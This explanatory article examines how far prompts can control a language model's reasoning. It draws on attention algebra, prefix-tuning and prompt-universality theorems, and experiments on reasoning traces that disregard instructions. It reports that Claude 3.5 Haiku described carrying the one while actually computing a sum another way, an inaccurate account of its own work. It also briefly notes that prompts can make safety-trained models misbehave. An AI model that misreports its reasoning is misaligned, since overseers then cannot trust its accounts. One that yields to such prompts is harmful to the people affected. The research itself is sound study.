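# Limits of prompting as a way to control a language model's reasoning and modules

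## Prompts, weights and what it means to control a model's reasoning

Prompting means controlling a language model by choosing its input text, called the prompt. A prompt can include a developer's standing instructions, worked examples and a user's request. Anyone who types a question into ChatGPT is prompting, and so is a company that builds a product on another company's model by writing rules for it. A prompt changes the model's input without changing the model itself. Researchers disagree about how much a prompt can control. It clearly affects the model's answer, but it is less clear how far it determines the reasoning that leads to that answer, or whether separate sections of one prompt can do separate jobs without interfering with each other.

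### How a model turns a prompt into text

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the fragment "so long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". Software picks one of the candidates at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If it picks "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77. Repeating these steps builds the reply one token at a time. Most common English words are one token each, but a 12-word German sentence in the textbook takes 27.

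A language model also answers questions by predicting the next token. If the text asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:", then "Charles" is a likely next token, because the training text contains many questions followed by their answers. Once "Charles" is there, "Darwin" is likely. An instruction works the same way, by making some continuations more likely and others less likely.

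The probabilities come from a neural network, and how the network processes an input depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which include the weights and some related numbers. Jurafsky and Martin divide training into four stages. Developers first train the model to predict enormous amounts of web text. They then train it on instructions paired with suitable responses, then on pairs of responses in which people or another model preferred one, and finally on multi-step problems with checkable answers. The weights don't change after training, so the model processes every prompt with the same weights, however long or ingenious the prompt is.

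Today's large language models are mostly transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to the running vector at each position in the text. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified:

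h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector at one position after layer ℓ. The attention part brings in information from other positions, while the feed-forward part works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so one pass through all the layers yields one new token. The vectors and other temporary numbers computed along the way are the model's activations, which depend on the input, unlike the weights.

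Attention is the part that matters most for prompting. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, set it out as follows. From the vector at position i the model computes a query, q, and from the vector at each position j it computes a key, k, and a value, v. The weight that position i gives to position j is, omitting a scaling constant,

a(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(qᵢ · kᵣ)

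so that a close match between query and key produces a large share, and the shares add up to one. The attention part then adds together the values from all positions, each in proportion to its share. Several such calculations, or heads, run side by side in every layer. In a model that writes from left to right, a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions.

An instruction can therefore affect later computation only through the vectors it produces at its own positions. The words "carry the one", for example, produce vectors that later positions take in to varying degrees. How much they take in, and what the layers then do with it, depends on matrices fixed during training. A prompt can supply input to the layers without being able to insert a step into them.

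### One sequence for everybody's text

A language model receives a conversation as one sequence of text, although a chat window shows each party's messages separately. The sequence usually begins with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions written by the developer. Petrov and colleagues state that a transformer has no separation between the system prompt, the user's text and its own response.

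Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a documentation page for a widely used software library, shows how a chat is converted into the text a model continues. In its example, a system message asks for replies in the style of a pirate, and a user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The software joins both messages into a single string, with special tokens to mark who is speaking, and adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues the string in pirate dialect. Without that last marker, it may continue the user's message instead. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model but use different markers, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones, because markers have only the effect that a model learned in training.

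Newer formats put more into the sequence. In an example from OpenAI's (2025) guide to the gpt-oss format, the sequence contains a system message, the developer's instructions, the user's question about the weather in San Francisco, the model's written reasoning, its call to a weather function and the function's result. The model then continues from there. The guide also ranks these roles for cases of conflict, with the system message at the top and tool output at the bottom. But the models learned this ranking by training on the format, and the same weights process a developer's rule and a stranger's pasted e-mail as tokens in one sequence.

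### The answer, the written reasoning and the computation

A prompt may be meant to control a model's answer, the steps it writes out, or its internal computation, and it can succeed at one of these and fail at another. For example, someone who writes the prompt "add 36 and 59 by carrying the one" may want the correct sum, 95. They may want the model to write out the steps, starting with adding six and nine to get fifteen, writing down the five and carrying the one. Or they may want the model to compute the sum that way internally, with a carry represented in its activations that contributes to the result.

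The written steps may appear in a scratchpad or in a reasoning trace, which is the text a reasoning model produces between special markers before its final answer. Neither is a record of the computation. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the user asks for 2 + 2. The trace contains only a restatement of the question and the words "Simple arithmetic" before the answer. It doesn't show the addition, so the adding must have happened in the activations.

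Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it has to answer straight away. The model uses two parallel paths. One estimates the sum at about 92, and the other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95. When researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it instead described the school method of carrying the one. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without that guidance.

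That experiment shows that a model can give a correct sum and a fluent account of carrying while computing the sum another way, so neither is good evidence of how the model worked. It doesn't show that an instruction to carry would fail, because nobody had given the model one and the explanation came after the answer. If the model writes its steps before the answer, each digit becomes part of the text that later passes read, and the model can use a written "carry 1" to work out the next digit. The instruction would then have changed the process, at least at the level of the text. The weights would still determine how the model adds six and nine, and it would take experiments to establish whether the final answer really depends on the written steps, a property called faithfulness.

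Other models add in other ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and propose that they add by manipulating it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. The same 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's feed-forward part, do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. They work on remainders, a method no engineer chose. In an example from Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the sum 6 + 8 leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, 4 when divided by 5 and 4 when divided by 10. The model computes these remainders in parallel, without carrying, and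 together with remainders for larger divisors they identify the answer as 14.

Feucht and colleagues tested this account by copying activations from a question about months into an ordinary addition prompt. In over 60% of cases, the model then produced the sum they had predicted, such as 14 (or, oddly, 114). They also copied activations from questions that the model gets wrong, such as twenty months after October. In 63% of those interventions, the model produced the correct sum, which is 30 in this example. The model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month, so a wrong answer can also follow correct addition.

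Answers, reasoning traces and internal computation take very different amounts of work to check. Researchers can check an answer against a key and a trace by reading it, but to check the computation they need access to the activations and much more time. Anthropic says that its method takes a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words, and that it captures a fraction of what the model computes. Feucht and colleagues had to amplify the relevant signals tenfold to steer the model's answers, which suggests that their account is incomplete too. Evidence about internal computation therefore tends to come from small models and short tasks, while evidence about answers and traces covers a much wider range of both. Reasoning models also follow instructions less well in their traces than in their answers, as the tests in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*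 show.

### Modules in software and modules in prompts

In ordinary software, a module is a part of a program with its own job, an interface and some isolation from the rest. The interface specifies what goes in and what comes out. Isolation means that other parts can't alter the module's variables directly, and that a name such as "total" can mean different things in different modules. A programmer can therefore rewrite the module that calculates tax and be fairly confident that the module that prints dates will behave as before.

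People who write long prompts have borrowed the word "module". *Instruction Bleed* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) whose behaviour comes mostly from text files that software joins together when the agent starts. Its main example is OpenClaw, an open-source project whose users combine one file for personality, several for skills and one for operating rules. The OpenClaw community has written more than 10,000 skill files, and no single author checks any combination as a whole. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) uses a smaller arrangement of the same sort, a playbook with one general module and one for each of six task categories.

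Such modules have jobs, but they aren't isolated from each other. Lin and Liu call a heading that introduces a persona "a writing convention, not a namespace boundary". Attention runs over the whole sequence, so any later position can draw on any earlier section. Lin and Liu argue that this removes the formal reason for assuming that sections won't interfere with each other. They add that it doesn't show interference in any particular prompt, since a model may have learned to treat headings sensibly, much as it learned to treat role markers.

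A developer can get closer to real modules by giving each job a separate call to the model. Each call then has its own sequence, and text in one cannot affect another unless the developer's code passes it along. That isolates the inputs. It leaves open whether the model, within each call, does the assigned job and only that. (Goodfire also uses "module" for the group of adding neurons inside Llama. That is a part which training produced, and no section of a prompt created it.)

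### Weak control, or the best cheap control there is

The sceptical thesis is that prompting gives only weak control over how a model reasons. In the theoretical version, Petrov and colleagues argue that text placed before an input can elicit or combine skills the model acquired in pretraining, but cannot teach it a task that requires new patterns of attention. On this view, adding "carry the one" to the sum may trigger a carrying procedure if the weights contain one, but will otherwise produce, at most, text about carrying. The more everyday version is that prompting is unreliable, because an instruction shifts the probabilities of a model's outputs without guaranteeing any particular one.

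*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, a NeurIPS 2025 position paper by Holtzman and Tan, takes nearly the opposite view. It calls prompting the primary way people study and control language models, and one of the most powerful. Prompting needs no access to the weights, works on models of any size that understand language well enough, and is easy to revise. The paper's best example is chain of thought, the finding that models solve more problems when a prompt gets them to write out their reasoning. The short sentence "Let's think step by step" was enough to change how models reach their answers, without any change to their weights. Developers later trained the habit into reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and Holtzman and Tan complain that the field then stopped crediting prompting for it.

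The dispute is partly about how much power prompting gives. If a model's weights hold many procedures, then choosing among them is considerable power, and "merely eliciting" a skill understates it. Holtzman and Tan do concede that methods that work on the model's internals may better suit tasks requiring "exact algorithmic control". Prompting is also brittle, meaning that small and seemingly meaningless changes in a prompt can drastically alter the output. Holtzman and Tan reply that this sensitivity reflects how much a model infers from limited context, and that it helps researchers find out what influences behaviour. This seems right as a defence of prompting as science. It is weaker as a defence of prompting as control, because someone who relies on a procedure needs the model to follow it when the request is reworded, and they accept that brittleness complicates control for users.

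Developers who want more control over a model's reasoning can use other methods. A scratchpad lets the model write intermediate steps before its answer, so that later tokens can depend on them. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, either by imitation of examples or by reinforcement learning. Activation steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. In a similar experiment, Anthropic swapped Claude's internal representation of Texas for that of California, and the capital it named changed from Austin to Sacramento. In a tool call, the model writes a request, an outside program such as a calculator carries it out, and the result is added to the sequence as more tokens.

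## Mathematical results on what a prompt can change

The claim that a prompt cannot teach a model new patterns of attention rests on a short algebraic argument that Petrov and colleagues worked out for prefixes, which are more powerful than prompts. For more control than words allow, researchers can train a few vectors and place them where the vectors for prompt words would go. These vectors form a soft prompt, and they need not match any word in the vocabulary. A prefix has trained vectors at every layer instead of only at the input. Every worded prompt has an equivalent soft prompt, and every soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, so anything a prefix can't do, a prompt can't do either. However, success with a prefix doesn't show that a worded prompt could achieve the same.

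### One attention head with a prefix

If a position attends to two earlier tokens whose exponentiated query-key scores are 8 and 2, the tokens get attention shares of 0.8 and 0.2. Adding a one-vector prefix with an exponentiated score of 10 raises the total from 10 to 20. The prefix then takes half of the attention, and the two tokens keep 0.4 and 0.1. Their ratio is still 4 to 1 because the prefix adds a term to the denominator without changing the numerators.

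In general, if the prefix takes a share a, every other share shrinks by the factor 1 − a. A head's output is the sum of the values weighted by their shares, so the new output is

t′ = a · W_V · s + (1 − a) · t

Here t is the output without the prefix, and W_V is the matrix, fixed in training, that turns a vector into a value. The text after the prefix changes a but not W_V · s, so the prefix pushes the head's output in one fixed direction by a varying amount. A prefix of ten vectors can combine up to ten such directions. But in the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues inspected, attention was divided among the vectors in nearly the same way for every input, so the combined direction barely changed.

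In the paper's example, if "tomato" attends most to "salad" in some context, no prefix can change that. Fine-tuning can, because it alters the matrices that produce the queries and keys, so it could turn an attention ratio of 4 to 1 into 1 to 4. The equation still allows a prefix considerable influence, because a layer has several heads and the prefix can take a different share of attention from each. If it takes 99% of one head's attention and 5% of another's, the first head passes on almost nothing about the text, while the second works much as before.

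### Tests on small transformers

Petrov and colleagues trained a tiny transformer, with one layer and one attention head, to sort ten digits into ascending order. It got the whole sequence right in 91% of cases. When they fine-tuned all its weights to sort in descending order, it reached 85%. When they instead trained only a one-vector prefix for the descending task, it reached 0%. The model had learned to attend first to the smallest digits, but a descending sort has to start with the largest.

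Another model was trained on four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. Its input didn't indicate which task to do, so it did each about a quarter of the time. For this model, a prefix was enough to select the task, with accuracies between 90% and 98%. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the attention part works on all four tasks in parallel, and the prefix's push determines which solution the feed-forward part passes on.

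Prefixes could also combine skills. With a prefix, a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks reached 93% on a new task, sorting upwards and then adding one. It reached only 1% on another new task, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs, although a transformer needs just two layers with two heads to do this. The prefix's size alone doesn't explain the failure. In a 4-layer model, a prefix reached 0% on the counting task, while LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small correction to the weight matrices, reached 92% with the same number of trained parameters.

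Petrov and colleagues conclude that if text in front of an input can only bring out what training put into the weights, then prompts that get a safety-trained model to misbehave show that the safety training hid the behaviour without removing it.

### What happens in later layers

The algebra is exact only where the vectors for the user's text are the same with and without the prefix. That holds in the first layer, and Petrov and colleagues confirmed on Meta's LLaMA that a first-layer prefix leaves the relative attention there unchanged. After that layer, each of the text's vectors contains some of the prefix's push, and the second layer computes its queries and keys from these altered vectors. Write m for the push W_V · s, and H for the fixed matrix that compares two vectors. If one ignores the feed-forward parts, the match between positions i and j in the second layer becomes, up to a scaling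 constant,

aᵢaⱼ · mᵀHm + aⱼ(1 − aᵢ) · tᵢᵀHm + aᵢ(1 − aⱼ) · mᵀHtⱼ + (1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ) · tᵢᵀHtⱼ

The last term is the original match, scaled down. The third contains tⱼ, so it can raise or lower the attention a token receives depending on what that token is. An instruction about numbers could, in principle, make the second layer attend more to every number in the text. Unlike fine-tuning, the prefix still can't change H, which determines what kinds of token match each other.

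Prompts change attention in any model with more than one layer, but how much is an open question. In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the limit on attention patterns applies to shallow transformers, not to the deep ones in use today. They trained prefixes for LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Reddit comments labeled by emotion. They then removed the prefix's share of attention in the final layer and rescaled the rest to add up to one. Any remaining difference from the original model was therefore a change in the ratios of attention among the other tokens, which is mathematically impossible in the first layer. They found that the patterns had changed significantly.

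The evidence for this is thin, consisting of heatmaps for one example from each of two datasets and a measure of how similar the models' internal vectors are at one layer of Qwen, where 1 means no difference. Prefixes of 16, 32 and 64 vectors gave similarities of 0.88, 0.82 and 0.80, against 0.998 for LoRA. Wang and colleagues use these figures as a proxy for changes in attention, but the vectors can also shift while the attention ratios stay the same, because the prefix adds its own contribution. Still, the finding is what we would expect from the second-layer formula, and it rules out the simple reading that text in front of an input leaves attention unchanged.

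Wang and colleagues also address why prefixes perform so poorly even though they can change attention. In one test, LLaMA2 sorted Wikipedia abstracts into 14 classes with 61% accuracy using a prefix and 90% using LoRA. They attribute the poor performance to the trade-off between a and 1 − a. A prefix that is long compared with the input takes a large share of the attention and leaves too little for the input, while a short prefix in front of a long input has hardly any effect.

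### Counting the prompts

Prompting is also limited by the number of possible prompts. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, receives one token from the user, and always replies with the single most likely token. Each of the three possible inputs can have any of three replies, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps from input to reply, but only three one-token prompts. As Petrov and colleagues point out, a one-token prompt therefore can't select an arbitrary map, whatever the model's weights are.

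Longer prompts weaken the counting argument. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 27 three-token prompts and 27 maps, so counting no longer rules out a prompt for every map, although many of the prompts might produce the same map. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, prompts must be 32,000 tokens long to match the number of maps. But people rarely want an arbitrary map, since most tasks they give a model have some regularity, and a short instruction can pick out a regular map if the model already computes it.

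This limit does not apply to soft prompts, because a vector can take infinitely many values. Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer in which a single trained vector can select any of the possible maps. The vector contains the whole table of replies, and the transformer looks up the right entry. The advantage is smaller in a real model. LLaMA-7B produced 24,426 different completions when each of its 32,000 tokens was used as a one-token prompt, and at least 46,812 when a single soft vector was varied.

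### Transformers built to obey prompts

Other theorems seem to support the opposite conclusion. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues proved in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) that, for any margin of error, there is a transformer that can approximate every function in a broad class to within that margin, given a suitable soft prompt for each function. The class contains the sequence-to-sequence functions whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input.

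The proof rounds inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of functions, and assigns each function its own prompt. It then constructs a transformer that computes whichever function the prompt indicates. If the input and the output are each one number between 0 and 1, and the grid has ten points, there are already 10¹⁰, or ten billion, functions. The transformer's weights must support all of them before anyone writes a prompt.

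Later work strengthened the result. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) credits Petrov and co-authors (2024) and Hu and colleagues (2025) with tighter limits on the transformer size required. Qiu and colleagues (2025) went further and constructed a transformer that can emulate any computable function when given the right prompt, according to *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

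These theorems are consistent with the limits on prefixes because their proofs use weights chosen with the prompts in mind, whereas someone prompting Llama or Claude can't change the weights. Petrov and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, a transformer with a feed-forward layer that multiplies everything by zero. That layer erases all information about the input, and no prefix at any layer can restore it. A trained model lies somewhere between these extremes, and neither construction shows where.

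The constructions can also be impractical. Meyer and colleagues calculated that one of them, by Hu and colleagues, would need a prompt of more than 10 to the power 10⁶⁴⁰ numbers to memorise just two pairs of inputs and outputs, each two tokens long. For comparison, the universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Wang and colleagues proved limits on prompting as well as its universality. If a single-layer transformer meets certain conditions, there are two input-output pairs that no prompt of any length can make it reproduce together. Under other conditions, no prompt can make even a deeper transformer produce exactly the same final vectors for two different inputs. Different final vectors can still yield the same word, so this second limit matters less for the text a model produces.

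### How much a prompt can make a model memorise

Meyer and colleagues proved bounds that apply to any transformer, not only to special constructions. They suppose that for every possible list of answers to k questions, there must be a prompt that makes the model give those answers. They again use a counting argument, adapted to continuous vectors. If its inputs stay within a fixed range, a transformer can magnify a small difference between two prompts by at most some factor L. Nearly identical prompts therefore have nearly identical effects, so only a limited number of prompts of a given length have distinct effects. Once k is large enough, there are more possible lists of answers than there are such prompts.

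The number of pairs a prompt can reliably store therefore grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and answers of ten tokens, the bound is about 500 pairs if we assume a magnifying factor of 1,000, vectors of length up to 30 and a tolerated error of 1, which are made-up but not unreasonable values. Beyond that, the fraction of possible answer lists that any prompt can produce shrinks exponentially as pairs are added. Listing the examples is therefore within a constant factor of the best possible encoding. The bound applies to soft prompts, and so also to prompts written in words.

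A second theorem caps the number of pairs no matter how long the prompt is. Meyer and colleagues present this as the first formal proof that models perform worse as their contexts grow longer, which users had already noticed. The cap is too high to explain that. Up to a constant that the proof doesn't specify, it is at least about (2Lr)ᵈ, where r is the length of the longest vector and d is the number of entries in each vector. In BERT-base, a small model from 2018, d is 768, so even if 2Lr were only 2, the cap would exceed 10²³⁰ pairs. When a model misses a fact in a prompt of 50,000 tokens, the cause must therefore be what the model learned, not the cap.

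Both theorems also concern answers that follow no pattern. A prompt that describes a rule can determine the answers to any number of questions if the model can apply the rule.

### Finding a prompt, and getting its length right

Yu and colleagues study hard prompts, which consist of actual tokens, and first consider how difficult they are to find. They define a task as a finite list of questions with answers. A suitable prompt is a single text that makes the right answers probable enough when placed before each question, and its length may not exceed a fixed power of the length of the longest answer. Deciding whether such a prompt exists is NP-complete. A proposed prompt is easy to check by running the model and computing the probabilities, but a fast general method for deciding whether one exists would also give a fast method for many other notoriously hard problems.

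The proof starts from one of those problems, 3-SAT, which is to decide whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions with three parts each. For any such list, Yu and colleagues construct a transformer and a task for which a suitable prompt exists exactly when some assignment satisfies the list. The result holds even when the task has only one question.

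NP-completeness concerns the worst case. The result shows that no method can solve every case in polynomial time (time that grows as a fixed power of the size of the problem) unless P equals NP, which is still an open question. It does not show that the search must take exponential time. The proof uses transformers with logic puzzles built into them, so it does not establish how hard it is to find a decent prompt for a trained model, which people do every day by trial and error.

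For some tasks, no amount of searching will find a prompt that works. Yu and colleagues show that for certain sets of questions, prompts of the permitted length cannot steer any transformer to every possible set of answers. Their proof uses two questions whose outputs grow more alike as the prompt gets longer, until the model can no longer give them different answers with enough confidence. The theorem depends on answers of unlimited length. If answers have a maximum length, then for most sets of questions one can build a transformer that prompts can steer to any set of answers.

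Prompts also fail when they are much too short or too long for the task. If the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt's influence fades as the model writes, because the prompt makes up a shrinking share of the text that each new position attends to. The prompt may strongly affect the opening, but it hardly improves the model's predictions averaged over the whole answer. If the prompt is much longer than the question and the answer, the model behaves almost identically for all questions that have the same length and the same last token. With N such questions and N different answers, the average loss can't fall much below ln N, the loss from guessing uniformly among the N answers.

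A small calculation shows the cause of the second failure. Suppose one token in the question has a raw score 10 higher than any token in the prompt, which makes its exponential about 22,000 times larger. That token still gets 96% of the attention against 1,000 prompt tokens, but only 2% against a million. Because the model's weights limit this difference in scores, a long enough prompt will always take nearly all the attention away from the question. The theorem doesn't give the required length, however, and for a model with sharply focused attention it may be longer than any prompt in use.

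Yu and colleagues advise keeping the prompt's length proportional to the answer's, but their proof that this avoids both failures covers only specially chosen transformers. The advice also fits poorly with practice, where developers put thousands of tokens of instructions before short questions and still get answers that vary with the question.

Their last result concerns prompts selected using a set of examples. To guarantee that such a prompt will do about as well on new questions, the number of examples has to be at least roughly proportional to the prompt's length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and a prompt of up to 100 tokens, it takes about 850,000 examples to ensure with 95% confidence that the success rate on the examples is within ten percentage points of the general success rate. The guarantee requires so many because it has to cover a search through every possible prompt of that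 length. For one prompt that a person wrote before looking at the test questions, standard statistics requires fewer than 200.

### Prompts as evidence about the task

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) explain prompting without relying on the details of attention. A model trained on many tasks, each with its own kind of sequence, predicts best if it infers the task from the start of a new sequence. The ideal model is a Bayesian predictor, which starts with a probability for each training task, updates these probabilities as tokens arrive, and weights each task's predictions accordingly. A prompt is evidence about the task. Enough evidence can concentrate nearly all the probability on one training task. However, a prompt usually can't divide the probability between two chosen tasks, and it can't raise the probability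 of a task that started at zero.

One experiment tested the account on coin flips. Small networks were trained on sequences of 100 flips, each sequence from a coin with a random chance of heads. The goal was then to find a prefix that would prepare the networks for one particular coin, with a 0.2 chance of heads. A soft prompt of six vectors produced the best possible predictions. None of the 64 possible prompts of six actual flips did, although the theory implies that a long enough run of flips would.

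In the harder version, each sequence came from one of two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and the network had to work out which. No prefix of six vectors produced the best possible predictions, and lengthening the prefix to 25 didn't help. Fine-tuning all the weights succeeded, as did LoRA on the transformer.

Before the first flip, an ideal predictor for the two coins gives heads a probability of 0.5. If the first flip is heads, the coin is probably the one that lands heads with probability 0.8, and the probability of another head rises to 0.68. A balanced prompt, such as five heads and five tails, doesn't convey this uncertainty between two coins to a network trained on all possible coins, because for that network a balanced run is evidence of a fair coin. One more head then moves its prediction only from 0.50 to 0.54. A longer prompt increases the mismatch because it concentrates the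 probability further on a single coin.

There are exceptions. If the training had contained only two coins, with chances of heads of one third and two thirds, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave both coins equally probable. Genewein and colleagues consider an idealised predictor trained on every computable kind of sequence. A suitable prompt can bring it arbitrarily close to any computable target, including the two-coin mixture, but the prompt may have to be very long, and nobody knows whether a short one would be enough.

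They also optimised a soft prompt of six vectors for the two-coin task on an untrained transformer with random weights. The transformer's predictions came close to the best possible over the first 50 flips, then deteriorated quickly. Prompts made of actual flips had no comparable effect. This result doesn't fit the idea that a prompt only elicits trained skills. Trained vectors can apparently use a network's structure in ways that tokens can't, which is another reason not to assume that successes with soft prompts extend to prompting in general.

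### From theorems to deployed models

A developer can't use any of these theorems to predict whether a given instruction will work on a given model. An instruction to add by carrying the one can't supply that skill if the weights lack it. Whether a commercial model lacks it depends on its training, and nobody has a complete list of what such a model can do. Genewein and colleagues concede that at this scale it is hard to say what would count as a new task. They also quote a more cautious wording of the conclusion by Petrov and colleagues, that these techniques "may not be able to learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns". Petrov and colleagues leave open how far their results carry over from toy problems to large models, but they suggest using the theory as a test. If even a trained prefix fails on a task, the model probably lacks a skill the task requires.

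The algebra also leaves out some ordinary uses, because it assumes that the prompt comes first. When someone pastes in a document and puts the instruction after it, the instruction's vectors in later layers depend on the document, and Petrov and colleagues say that their results need not apply. The same is true of text that the model writes itself, because each written step depends on the question and becomes input for the next. Genewein and colleagues cite Schuurmans and colleagues (2024), who argue that language models generating text in this way are computationally universal.

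Most of the theorems are about outputs. In a universality proof, a prompt succeeds if the model gives 95 as the sum, however it computes it. The attention algebra is the main exception, but it constrains only a single operation within a layer, not a whole procedure such as carrying. The mathematics does refute the general claim that a good enough prompt can get any model to do any task. The one-layer sorting model is a counterexample because it fails even to put ten digits in reverse order.

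## Experiments that tell a model how to reason

Researchers have also tested directly whether models follow instructions about how to reason. Instructions about form are the easiest to test, because a short program can check whether a reasoning trace contains commas, whereas deciding whether a trace uses inductive reasoning takes judgement.

### Six simple rules for a trace

Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, put 300 questions to six reasoning models and attached to each question one instruction about how to reason. The questions came from five existing tests, which range from school arithmetic to competition mathematics and graduate-level science. There were six kinds of instruction:

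- reason only in a given language, such as French or Hindi
- stay under a word limit
- end the reasoning with an exact phrase, such as "THIS REASONING WAS PRODUCED BY AI"
- put the reasoning in JSON, a format for structured data
- write only in capital letters
- use no commas

Programs checked whether the models complied. The models ranged from 14 billion to 671 billion parameters and included DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Kwon and colleagues left out closed models such as Claude because the interfaces to those models didn't provide the traces.

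Each model got every question twice, with two versions of the prompt. One applied the instruction to the reasoning trace. The other told the model to set out its reasoning in the answer and applied the same instruction there. On average, the models complied in 15.6% of traces and 57.3% of answers. Qwen3-235B, which had the highest compliance in answers, complied in 78.7% of its answers and 25.0% of its traces.

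Both versions involve written reasoning, so the difficulty of putting reasoning into JSON or capitals can't by itself explain the gap. But the comparison isn't perfectly even, because by the time a model writes its answer, it has usually solved the problem and only has to present the solution.

No model's reasoning trace ever complied with the instructions to use JSON or capitals, which accounted for 90 of the 300 questions. GPT-OSS-120B did follow the JSON instruction in 75% of its answers. Language was the main exception, as DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language. The other models all scored above 27% on language, but a model that always reasoned in English would score about 27%, because 14 of the 52 language instructions asked for English.

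The word limit also needs a baseline, because some traces are short anyway. Kwon and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B without any instruction and, for each source of questions, set the limit at the 20th percentile of its trace lengths. GPT-OSS-120B would therefore score about 20% by ignoring the instruction. The main text describes a separate limit for each model, but according to the appendix, all six models had the limits set from GPT-OSS-120B's traces, because it typically wrote the shortest ones. The other five models would usually score less than 20% by ignoring the instruction, so a 20% baseline is too high for them.

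In one example, Kwon and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 to use fewer than five words of reasoning to add 10 and 5. The model began its trace by writing that "the user wants me to reason with responses under 5 words", which already broke the limit, and then gave the correct answer, 15. The instruction clearly influenced the trace, since the model restated it, but it didn't control the trace's length.

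### Harder problems, clearer wording and a second attempt

Compliance in traces was lowest on the hardest questions. Kwon and colleagues correlated each model's accuracy with its compliance across the five sources of questions, and the correlation averaged 0.78. Length might explain this, since harder problems produce longer traces, which have more chances to include a comma. Adjusting for length reduced the correlation from 0.86 to 0.34 for Qwen3-235B and from 0.39 to 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1, but it stayed at 0.6 or higher for the other four models. With only five data points per model, none of these figures is very reliable.

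Compliance in answers also seems to fall on hard problems. Qwen3-235B's compliance rate was 70 percentage points higher in its answers than in its traces on school arithmetic, but only 26 points higher on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Compliance in its traces was never high enough for a rise there to explain the smaller gap, so compliance in its answers must have fallen sharply.

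A model might not be able to identify which part of its output people call "reasoning". Kwon and colleagues therefore tried a prompt that identified the reasoning as the text between the special markers, and found no significant difference in the three models they tested.

A second attempt helped more, though mostly because the researchers repeated only the failures, so compliance could hardly have fallen. When a trace broke its instruction, they told the model so, showed it the earlier attempt and asked the question again. Compliance rose by 16.6 percentage points on average. The gain was largest for the word limit, and Kwon and colleagues point out that a model reviewing an earlier attempt often writes less than one starting afresh. Even with the second attempt, compliance stayed below 45% for every model.

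### One set sentence

Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are* while studying something else. They had found that certain habits in a trace, such as checking whether a method applies to the problem, tended to appear with correct answers. To test whether the habits caused the correct answers, they wanted to tell models to adopt or drop them. They started with a minimal instruction to begin the reasoning with the sentence "I am a large language model."

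The researchers used 198 graduate-level science questions and counted a success if the sentence appeared anywhere in the first 100 words of the reasoning trace. Only Qwen3-8B and Magistral-Small succeeded more than half the time, and only slightly. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote the sentence in about 90% of its responses, but mostly at the end of its reasoning. Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B tended to put it at the start of the answer instead, and Qwen3-1.7B almost never wrote it.

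The models also failed with "I will verify my understanding of the question before proceeding to solve it," so they probably didn't fail just because the earlier sentence was an odd request that had nothing to do with science. Among the models that sometimes succeeded, compliance varied with the subject of the question. Magistral-Small complied more often on programming questions and less often on mathematics, and Qwen3-8B did the opposite.

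These failures are more informative than those with JSON, because copying a short sentence takes no skill and hardly interferes with solving the problem. Several models did copy the sentence, but in the wrong place. Chen and colleagues got the changes they wanted by switching off the Qwen3 models' thinking mode and having them summarise their old traces, edit the summaries and expand them again. Three of the four models they tested became more accurate when given the edited traces as their reasoning. So the models could write the kind of trace the researchers wanted, but not when instructed to do so during reasoning.

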